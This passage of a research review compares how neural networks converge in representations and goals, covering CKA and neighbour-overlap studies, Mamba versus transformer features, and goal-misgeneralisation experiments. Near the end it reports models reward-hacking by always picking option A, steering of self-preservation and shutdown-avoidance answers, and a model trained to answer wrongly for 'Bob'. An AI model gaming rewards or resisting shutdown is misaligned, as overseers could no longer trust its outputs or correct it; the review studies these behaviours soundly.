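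Shi and colleagues object that calibrating the best score over layers can itself remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and the threshold τ tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer with the best real score. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. Calibration changes their scores to 0.38 and 0.27, reversing their order. If the threshold rose because of a layer that contributed nothing to the larger model's score, the reversal is weak evidence about convergence.

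To test this, they measured how the best CKA changed with model size in four families of language models. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between the best CKA and model size, averaged over vision models, so 1 means that the best CKA always rises with size.

| Language model family | Parameters | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
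| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues chose a layer at the middle or end of the network in advance, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family. Correcting CKA to have a chance level of zero also left its trend in place.

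This is a good reason not to treat global convergence as refuted, but it is weak evidence that global convergence occurs. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends rest on three models each, too few for statistical significance. Both the global and neighbour trends are also fragile, because they depend heavily on how researchers treat a few extreme activations. Huh and colleagues clip these activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues only normalised the length of each representation instead, the mid-layer trends in BLOOMZ went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

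### Finer comparisons on larger test sets

Neighbour overlap held up well after calibration, but its meaning depends on the size of the test set. Among 1,024 assorted pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car might just be the other vehicles, so two models could share those neighbours by grouping vehicles together. A million pictures would include many cars, and the models would have to agree on which cars are most alike.

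*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested how the overlap between two models' nearest neighbours changes as the set being searched grows. It compared DINOv2, a vision model, with OpenLLaMA, a language model. With 10 neighbours per item (k = 10), the overlap fell from 0.135 in a set of 1,024 items to 0.008 in a set of 15 million. At k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The paper's illustrations suggest that the overlap falls because the two models find different close matches in a larger set. For a picture of a car, the vision model may retrieve a car in the same pose, while the language model retrieves a caption about the same make.

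An overlap of 0.008 among 15 million items is still about 12,000 times the chance level, so the models have something in common. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail, and that an overlap of about 1% indicates only coarse agreement. When they enlarged the test set but kept the number of neighbours compared at 1% of the items, overlap stayed stable. They also point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is also coarse.

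Shi and colleagues accept the measurements but interpret them differently. With k fixed, a larger test set compares the models over shorter distances, so at least part of the fall in overlap comes from a change in what the score measures. In their own experiment, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 photographs. For pairs of vision models, the typical decline implies a fall of a bit more than half over the same range. Overlap between Pythia language models that differed only in their seed hardly declined.

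The disagreement is partly about what "convergence" means. Both groups find that vision and language models share broad categories but agree much less at a fine scale. This drop in agreement is evidence against convergence on a single representation, which the Platonic hypothesis proposes, but not against the weaker claim that the models share broad categories.

The results favour convergence more for networks trained on the same kind of data. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the test set to a million and 15 million items, pairs of language models (such as OpenLLaMA at two sizes) and pairs of vision models (such as DINOv2 and CLIP's vision encoder) still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. The researchers also gave models ImageNet photographs, or detailed captions of them, and correlated two models' rankings of the distances between items within a class. Six language models had correlations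 of 0.94 to 0.98 with each other, even across families. Language models therefore seem to order fine distinctions within a category in much the same way, although vision models order them differently.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend, in which more capable language models overlapped more with the vision model DINOv2, continued in newer language models. They tested 55 models on the 1,024 Wikipedia items. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by common-sense or text-prediction benchmarks. When they used knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, overlap levelled off as capability rose, and a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap worse than guessing their average.

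### Shared relations without shared distances

The contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap may instead come from CKA's dependence on numerical similarities, since neighbour overlap depends only on which items are neighbours. The measures also differ in scope, as CKA is global and neighbour overlap is local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed both features at once and attributed the result to the difference in scope.

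Separating them required a global measure that ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of n−1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. Two models match on this measure if their trees contain the same links, whatever the lengths. After calibration, tree overlap was above chance for all of the same 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the pairs was 0.968.

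You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more its distance differed between the models, after putting the distances on a common scale. With d_X and d_Y as the two distances, the weight is

w = exp( −|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ ),

where a smaller τ is stricter (this τ has nothing to do with the calibration threshold). At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to about 0.39. At τ = 0.01, a difference of only 1% does roughly the same. As the requirement tightened from no weighting to τ = 0.1 and then 0.01, neighbour overlap fell to 39% and then 6% of its original value, and tree overlap fell to 35% and 5.5%. Some fall is inevitable because the weights can only reduce the score. The more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened, for both measures. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items belong together,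 locally and globally, much more than on distances.

But the global half of that conclusion is doubtful. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, so tree overlap includes a good deal of neighbour overlap. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were nearest-neighbour links, which makes the correlation of 0.968 much less surprising. The remaining links connect separate clusters and carry the global information. Models shared more of these than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that the number rises with model size.

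They explain much of the dispute by ranking the criteria by strength. If two models assign the same distance to every pair of items, they must also put the distances in the same order. Models that order the distances the same way must have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. The reverse implications do not hold, so two models can pass a test of neighbours and fail a test of distances without the studies contradicting each other. By this ranking, the Platonic hypothesis makes a claim about distances, the strongest criterion, while most of its evidence concerns neighbours, one of the weakest.

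Vision and language models differ in how they order distances, not only in how they stretch the scale. Shi and colleagues predicted one model's squared distances from the other's, and found that allowing any order-preserving curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line did. The models' agreement is therefore only partial, even by the weaker criteria.

### What untrained networks show about architecture

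These studies measure how similar networks are, but they don't show what causes the similarity. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 instruction-tuned language models with untrained versions that had the same design but random weights. The models came from eight families, had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and were given 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

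Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared transformer design, and that training makes models less similar. Training data cannot explain why untrained networks are similar, since they have not learned from any. Their nearest-neighbour overlap is also too high to be due to chance, which would give about 0.006 with k = 5 and 800 problems.

But the inputs could explain this similarity. A network with random weights will often produce similar activations for two texts that share many words. Two such networks could then arrange the 800 problems similarly because some of the problems resemble each other, with the networks' design making little difference. All 14 models are transformers, so the experiment cannot distinguish this from an effect of the transformer design. Comparing an untrained state-space model with untrained transformers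 would help. A score around 0.86 would make the inputs the likelier explanation, while a far lower score would be good evidence that a shared architecture makes networks similar before training.

The experiment also does not establish that the similarity of trained models is a remnant of their shared design. Training could destroy most of the initial similarity and create a different kind, and the average CKA could still fall from 0.864 before training to 0.612 after. The remnant explanation is harder to maintain for the middle layers, where trained models reached a CKA of 0.944, higher than the average for untrained ones. Whether training makes transformers more or less alike may therefore depend on which layers one includes.

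The untrained baseline is still valuable, because it shows that a high score between two trained networks is not by itself evidence that they learned the same thing. Shuffling the inputs controls only for similarity that would arise between unrelated sets of items. It destroys the real correspondence between untrained networks that process the same items, so a study of learned convergence needs both controls.

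Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models. Usama and Chang interpret this to mean that the models encode a problem similarly but differ in how they answer it. Part of the drop may occur because the last layers prepare the next token and the families have different vocabularies, so late activations could differ even when two models are about to give the same answer. Doshi and colleagues found a similar pattern with their synthetic languages.

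### From arranging inputs to preferring one

CKA and neighbour overlap describe how a network arranges its inputs, which in these studies were mostly captioned pictures and test problems. None of the studies offered a model two options and recorded which it chose. Similar representations make it more plausible that two models draw the same distinctions between options, such as which tasks are tedious or which outcomes are harmful. The models could still favour opposite options, as in the example of the reward model with flipped signs.

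Usama and Chang's comparison of representations with answers comes closest to testing this step. For each pair of models, they separated the problems that both models answered the same way from those that the models answered differently. The average similarity (CKA) was 0.906 when the answers matched and 0.951 when they did not. Similarity probably doesn't cause the disagreement, because models tended to have more similar representations of hard problems in every subject except mathematics, and hard problems leave more room for different wrong answers. But the result shows that two models can have very similar representations of a set of problems and still answer them differently.

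Models may also share information that has little effect on what they do. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the classifier relied on, between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers changed, depending on the set of problems. The test covers only information that a linear classifier can find. If the result generalises, two models could both represent that an option is harmful while only one uses that information in choosing.

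The other limitation is that most of these comparisons did not use models trained on the same data. Vision models and language models learn from different data, and different families of language models learn from different but overlapping collections of text. If two families have similar representations, the cause could be the overlap in their data or their shared transformer design. The clearest exceptions are the early convolutional networks and the pairs of Pythia models, which were trained on the same data. However, the models in each pair also had the same architecture, so these comparisons show the effect of changing the seed but not the effect of changing the architecture.

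## Language models of different architecture trained on the same text

A few studies vary the architecture of a language model while keeping its training text the same or nearly the same. They come closest to isolating the effect of architecture, but they measure internal features, next-word predictions and skills. No published study seems to have compared the preferences of such models.

### How a model carries earlier text forward

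Attention can look up any earlier token. If a text has already mentioned the Royal Society of Edinburgh and then repeats "the Royal Society of", an attention layer can find the first occurrence and copy the word that followed it. A recurrent layer has only its fixed-size state, which may no longer contain the name. Merrill and colleagues calculate that, for a text of about 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer in a seven-billion-parameter model stores 512 mebibytes, while a recurrent layer in their Olmo Hybrid stores about one mebibyte.

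Recurrent layers are better suited to following a long series of changes. The ones in Olmo Hybrid, called Gated DeltaNet layers, keep a matrix S and update it at each token:

S_new = α S_old (I − 2β k kᵀ) + v kᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length one that selects which part of the state to change, v is the new content, and α makes old content fade. The part of S that lies along k gets multiplied by 1 − 2β, so β = 1/2 erases it and β = 1 reverses its sign. Suppose S has two columns, which hold the values of the variables a and c in a program. With k = (1, −1)/√2, α = β = 1 and v = 0, the matrix in brackets becomes

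[0 1; 1 0],

which exchanges the columns. A single update has carried out the instruction "swap a and c". (In practice α and β stay slightly below 1, so the swap is approximate.) Mamba's update only fades the old state and adds to it, so it cannot swap entries in this way. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory it cannot follow arbitrarily long sequences of such updates.

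### Next-word predictions

The study with the most closely matched training data examines how predictions change during pretraining. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small models with the same tokenizer: six transformers (Pythia), six Mamba models and six recurrent networks (RWKV). For each of six random seeds, the three architectures read the same text in the same order, about two billion tokens in total.

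The researchers then recorded the log-probability each model gave to each of about 78,000 words in sentences the models had not seen. From the 80th of 4,000 training steps onwards, the correlation between any two models' log-probabilities was at least 0.93, whether the models differed in seed or in architecture.

This is good evidence that architecture has little effect on ordinary word prediction, at least in models of 130 to 169 million parameters, but much weaker evidence about preferences. By step 80 the models had read only about 2% of their training text. Early in training, their predictions mostly follow how common each word is, and later they rely more on the few preceding words. After the first steps, word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context always explained at least half of the variation in log-probabilities across all the models in the study.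 Two models' predictions can therefore correlate strongly because both models have learned that "the" is common. A difference over "love" and "freedom" on one prompt would barely change a correlation over 78,000 words.

### Matching features between Mamba and a transformer

Models that make similar predictions could still use different internal concepts. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) was the first to compare those concepts in detail, using published versions of Pythia, with 160 million parameters, and Mamba, with 130 million. Both models had the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Their training was less closely matched than in the previous study, because separate groups trained them with their own settings.

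Comparing individual units does not work here. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, and Mamba has no close counterpart to some of the units in a transformer. Wang and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. For an activation vector x, the strength of feature i is

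f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i),

and the autoencoder reconstructs x as the sum of f_i d_i, where d_i is the direction in activation space that belongs to feature i. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features:

‖x − Σ f_i d_i‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The penalty pushes most features to zero on any given token. The remaining features often correspond to something recognisable, such as website addresses or return statements in code. In both models, the autoencoders expanded each layer's 768 activations into 24,576 features.

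Wang and colleagues matched features between Pythia and Mamba by running both models on the same million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they searched every layer of Mamba for the feature whose strength correlated most with its own. They ran the same search on other pairs to see how high a correlation they could reasonably expect.

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Individual units, Pythia and Mamba | near 0 |
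| Features, Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features, two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.76 |
| Features, two sets of autoencoders trained on one Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with changing the seed. More than 60% of Pythia's features matched Mamba about as well as they matched the other Pythia model. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 3 of Pythia's 12 usually had its match around layer 6 of Mamba's 24. The results for RWKV were similar, with slightly lower correlations.

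The comparison with a second seed makes this much more informative than a similarity score alone, though it slightly favours Mamba, which has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates for each match. More seriously, the best matches were mostly simple features, which respond to a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. Both models receive the token as input, so even untrained networks might contain a matching feature for an opening bracket. Wang and colleagues did not test untrained networks.

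Features with more complex meanings usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. They also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so architecture is probably not the main reason for the weaker match. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate complexity from 1 to 5, with "feelings of togetherness" as an example of a 5. So few features received a 5 that the researchers left that category out of their chart. Moral concepts are presumably closer in complexity to togetherness than to simple features such as brackets, so the study probably has little evidence about them.

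### The same algorithm built from different parts

Wang and colleagues also compared how the models perform one simple task. When a text contains A followed by B and later A again, language models tend to predict B. In transformers, a pair of attention heads does this. The first marks B with the information that A came before it. When A appears again, the second finds the token with that mark and copies it.

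Mamba has no attention heads, so the researchers looked for the parts responsible by swapping in activations from a text where a different token followed A. Swapping the state in layer 17 lowered Mamba's score for B by 8 to 10 units on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the odds of B by a factor of several thousand. No other layer had an effect of more than 2 units. Changing the input to the layer-17 state at B itself had almost no effect, while changing it one token later lowered the score by 9 to 17 units.

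Mamba stores the pair A and B one token late. A small convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, combines A and B at the token after B and writes both into the state. The researchers call this the "off-by-one" pattern and found it again in a task about who gave an object to whom. They don't know why it occurs, since Mamba could in principle store B immediately.

The two models therefore make the same prediction using a similar algorithm that runs on different components. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour and, by the same reasoning, the same preferences.

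### The 99.98% figure

Nagaraj and colleagues (2026) later reported much stronger convergence in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that 99.98% of the features in a middle layer of Mamba had a "strong" match in a middle layer of Pythia. They used the same Mamba model as Wang and colleagues but a smaller Pythia, with 70 million parameters, trained on a version of the Pile with duplicates removed.

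Nagaraj and colleagues recorded whether each feature was active on each of 10 million tokens, rather than correlating the strength of features. They scored each pair of features by its Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both were active divided by the number on which at least one was. Every Mamba feature's best score fell between 0.234 and 0.412, and a score above 0.35 counted as strong. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that both are active on about 52% of the tokens where either given one is. The researchers set the cut-off after seeing the scores. With a cut-off of 0.42, the share of Mamba features with a strong match would have been 0% instead of 99.98%.

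Whether 0.35 beats chance depends on how often the features are active, which the paper does not report. If two unrelated features are each active on a fraction p of tokens, their expected score is about

p / (2 − p).

The score expected by chance is 0.005 for features active on 1% of tokens, but 0.38 for features active on 55%. A Pythia feature that is active on every token also scores 0.38 with any Mamba feature active on 38% of tokens, whatever either feature represents.

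The narrow range of scores looks more like a side effect of how often the features are active than like agreement about concepts. A score of 0.35 would be impressive for rarely active features, which sparse autoencoders are supposed to produce, but the scores for such features should vary widely. Features for single tokens should match almost perfectly, as they did for Wang and colleagues, yet no pair scored above 0.412.

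Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no chance baseline and that their cut-offs only describe the observed scores. They also note that the Pythia dictionary had 32,768 features and the Mamba dictionary 12,288, which gave each Mamba feature more possible matches. Shifting one model's record by a few thousand tokens and repeating the search would provide a baseline, much as shuffled pairings do for CKA. Until someone does this, the 99.98% figure adds very little to the earlier result.

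### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

The models so far are small by current standards. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid have about seven billion parameters each, and Merrill and colleagues trained the hybrid on about six trillion tokens. The comparison is imperfect because they used an improved data mix that the developers had prepared for a larger Olmo 3 model. They also changed the learning-rate schedule and the method for extending the models to long texts. In preliminary runs with the original data mix, the early trends were similar.

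Among smaller models trained on identical data with identical optimiser settings, the hybrid predicted text better than the transformer at every size tested, from 60 million to one billion parameters. The data mix is therefore unlikely to explain all of the larger hybrid's advantage.

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, examined where that advantage comes from. They gave both seven-billion-parameter models the same text and calculated, for each token,

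gap = log P_hybrid(token) − log P_transformer(token).

A positive gap means the hybrid gave a higher probability to the token that came next. In prose, the average gap was 0.038 for content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 for function words such as "of" and "the". The hybrid's probability was therefore about 4% higher for a typical content word and 2% higher for a typical function word. The gap was still larger for content words after the researchers controlled for frequency and difficulty.

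The hybrid's advantage almost disappeared on the last token of long repeated phrases, which attention can copy, and was smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones. The pattern was similar in controlled tests, where the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role, or which object had which property, and the transformer was better at supplying the closing bracket for one opened earlier. Li and Merrill hypothesize that recurrent layers help a model keep track of people and things as a text develops.

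Models with similar overall performance can still differ in what they predict well. Li and Merrill also compared a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model, each with one billion parameters and trained on the same data mix. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent model had about the same average loss. But the recurrent model was better at predicting content words that it could not copy from earlier in the text, and it gave the last token of a repeated five-token phrase a probability roughly 10% to 18% lower than the models with attention did.

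These comparisons use one training run of each design, so they cannot show how much two transformers with different seeds would differ. But the pattern matches what theory predicts for the two mechanisms, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The hybrid's largest gain, on content words such as "love" and "freedom", gives little reason to expect the models to disagree about love or freedom. The gap measures how well each model predicts the words a human author wrote. Both models could get better at predicting love poems and libertarian essays without either coming to favour one value over the other. An architecture that keeps better track of who did what might still judge a complicated moral story differently.

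### Tuned models and the missing preference test

A few matched pairs have been through instruction and preference tuning, after which preferences matter most. Merrill and colleagues tuned Olmo Hybrid with much of the Olmo 3 recipe. The data differed somewhat in an early stage that teaches the model to reason at length, but the later instruction-tuning data and the preference data for DPO were identical. The table gives scores before and after DPO.

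| Test | Olmo 3 before | Olmo 3 after | Hybrid before | Hybrid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 51.0 | 69.3 | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| Quality of chat responses (AlpacaEval) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 25.6 | 56.3 |

The same preference data changed the two models by very different amounts. They had equal scores in competition mathematics before DPO, but afterward Olmo 3 had more than twice the hybrid's score. The hybrid gained more in chat quality. These results do not establish that architecture caused the difference, because the models also differed in earlier training, the mathematics test has only 30 problems, and the hybrid's scores were sensitive to the software settings used to generate its answers. Still, shared preference data cannot be assumed to have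 the same effect on two models, even when they are as closely matched as these.

None of these tests measures what the models prefer. AlpacaEval records how much a judge likes a model's responses. Merrill and colleagues say they did not consider what the change of architecture means for safety, and they suggest safety evaluations as future work.

An earlier study, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), tested a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters and BTLM, a transformer with about three billion. Both had been pretrained on the SlimPajama dataset, and the researchers tuned both on the same chat data. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including whether a model accepts changes to itself, tries to avoid being shut down, or takes a smaller reward now over a larger one later. In one question, users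 want the model to use more slang, and it must consent or refuse.

These questions are relevant, but the researchers were studying whether they could steer the answers. For each behaviour, they averaged a model's activations over answers that showed it and over answers that did not, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations pushes the model towards the behaviour, and subtracting it pushes the model away. The largest change in probability was about 0.15 in Mamba, for self-preservation, and about 0.2 in the transformer, for making up facts. Steering barely changed sycophancy in either model.

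This suggests that both architectures have internal directions related to some of the same behaviours. It does not show whether they make the same choices without steering. Steering could shift the probability of an answer by 0.15 in both models even if that probability starts at 0.2 in one and 0.7 in the other. Paulo and colleagues do not compare the two models' unsteered answers question by question.

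Another of their experiments shows why such a comparison would need the models' answers themselves. They trained both models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and incorrectly when it contained "Bob". They then fitted simple classifiers to the models' activations on the "Alice" prompts. On harder questions with "Bob", the best classifier still identified the correct answers moderately well, scoring 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for the transformer, where 0.5 is chance. In both architectures, then, the activations contained information about the truth that the model's answer did not reflect.

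Research on morality in matched models has also focused on representations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares how two kinds of OLMo transformer, trained on similar but not identical text, represent moral concepts. It does not ask either kind to choose between options.

The effect of architecture on preferences therefore remains untested, and any conclusion about it has to be inferred from features, predictions and skills. The weights of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are public, so researchers could give both models the same choices without any new pretraining.

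## Experiments in which training leaves the goal ambiguous

Small agents and classifiers take so little compute to train that researchers can train hundreds of them and test directly whether the same training produces the same goal. They design a task in which pursuing either of two goals earns the same reward throughout training, then test the trained models where the two goals require different actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this design. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. In such an environment, an agent's success in training is not evidence of which objective it has learned.

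### CoinRun

The best-known experiment of this kind, from 2021, appears in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). It used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that sought the coin would have earned the same reward as one that just ran right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

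When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often, and more randomisation reduced the misses further.

The agents' networks had two outputs, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable to see what each had learned. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases. The two outputs had different training objectives, but they shared most of their layers and learned from the same experience, and they still ended up with different substitutes for the coin.

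CoinRun is weaker evidence that separately trained agents diverge. The agents behaved consistently across random seeds, so they converged, but on a goal the designers did not intend.

### Colour against shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently following colour rather than shape.

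*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined this result with more than 1,000 agents. It found that the original game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half of the time but the gem invisible only about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version with a 5 × 5 maze, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that stayed visible. This also cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes.

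They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes. Each test maze contained two objects, and an agent's preference for an object was the share of mazes in which it reached that object first. Agents sometimes step on an object by accident, and an agent heading for a yellow line crossed an invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated 80% as a full preference. They measured competence separately, by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which averaged about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random.

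The agents differed only in their random seed. The seed set both the initial weights and the mazes used in training, so the agents' data came from the same source but were not strictly identical.

Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study, though several had no preference. Given a yellow gem and a green line, many agents chose the line, others chose the gem, and most remained competent. Changing the seed alone could turn an apparent preference for colour into an apparent preference for shape.

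The explanation seems to be that the agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line in the red channel, the green channel or both. A green line looks just like the yellow line from training in the green channel but not in the red channel, where a yellow gem is still bright. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agents differed mainly in which channel they had happened to rely on. In another 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the preference between a green and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in the preference between a yellow gem and a red line.

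This explanation is incomplete. In the green channel, the gem is as bright as the line, so agents that choose a green line over the gem presumably respond to shape as well. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the goal appears only in the red channel. These agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

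Rare exceptions appeared in a larger run. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another preferred purple lines and did worse than a randomly moving agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue. The researchers searched many measurements for anything unusual, and a single case gives only a rough idea of how common such agents are. But a strong preference over 1,000 mazes is unlikely to be measurement noise, and an experimenter who trained five or ten agents would probably never see such an agent.

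### Earlier goals and the order of training

More recent maze agents have tended to follow shape more than colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, most of them on one goal and then another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. A single score for each object correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice for about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, although nothing in training required them to rank objects. These agents and those of Langosco and colleagues were all convolutional networks, so using this broad type of architecture does not determine whether an agent follows colour or shape.

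Goals from the first stage persisted through the second. Brown and Young model this by treating an object's value as the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a target. Suppose the target is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 0.5 each. A black cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it next adds only 0.25 each to "black" and "cross".

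| Order of training | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then black cross | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1.00 | 1.25 |

In this example, both agents train on the same two goals, but each ends up preferring the one it learned first. Order also affected the real agents' preferences, though a version of the model that ignored order predicted their choices almost as well as one that included it. The researchers used only one seed for each training history, so part of the difference between any two agents could be chance.

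### Classifiers with different architectures

None of these maze studies compares architectures. Researchers have compared them using classifiers, which label inputs rather than pursue goals, but the logic of the test is the same.

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained networks to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Every valid string in training had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every invalid string met neither condition. A network could therefore succeed by counting parentheses or by checking the nesting. The test strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers of each but were not properly nested.

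All the networks in the comparison labelled at least 99% of ordinary strings correctly. On the test strings, 66 of the 270 transformers (24%) followed the counting rule every time, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. The LSTMs, an older recurrent design, all followed the nesting rule on more than 60% of the test strings, and none learned the counting rule.

This is good evidence that architecture affects which rule a network learns from the same data, but the architectures also differed in size. The LSTMs had about 250,000 parameters and the transformers between 53,000 and 153,000. Depth mattered a great deal among the transformers, since 61 of the 66 that always counted had a single layer and none had two. The seed could matter as much as depth. Changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data sometimes moved a transformer's score on the test strings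 by more than 90 percentage points. Architecture made some rules more likely, but often did not determine which one a particular network learned.

Pretraining can have a similarly large effect. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were the same. In training, the objects either matched in colour, texture and shape or differed in all three, so any one feature was enough to give the right answer. The table shows how often a vision transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image, answered "same" when only some features matched (medians over five seeds).

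| What the two objects share | Trained from scratch | Pretrained with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 0% |
| Shape only | 15% | 1% |
| Texture only | 17% | 3% |
| Colour only | 86% | 12% |
| Colour and texture | 96% | 89% |
| All three | 97% | 100% |

When trained from scratch, the transformer relied almost entirely on colour. After CLIP pretraining, colour alone was rarely enough, though colour and texture together usually were. The transformer trained from scratch was 92.9% accurate on new coloured objects, but only 62.6% accurate when the researchers masked colour and texture. A convolutional network trained from scratch on the same pictures showed no such bias towards colour or texture, but it had about a quarter as many parameters, so size rather than architecture could explain the difference.

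Changing the size of a network within one architecture does not always change which feature it favours. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) trained convolutional networks of three depths and six widths on photographs of faces in which two features, such as sex and high cheekbones, predicted the label equally well. The favoured feature depended on the pair but was consistent across sizes.

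### Language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a language-model counterpart to CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always at option A. They then used reinforcement learning to train ten instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on the same questions, in most cases with three seeds. A model could earn full reward either by solving the problems or by always choosing A.

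On test questions with shuffled answers, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and was right 26% of the time, about what guessing would give. The Llama model with eight billion parameters chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. The same training data affected the models very differently, and size alone does not explain the differences. But the families differ in pretraining data as well as design, so the experiment does not show that architecture caused the differences.

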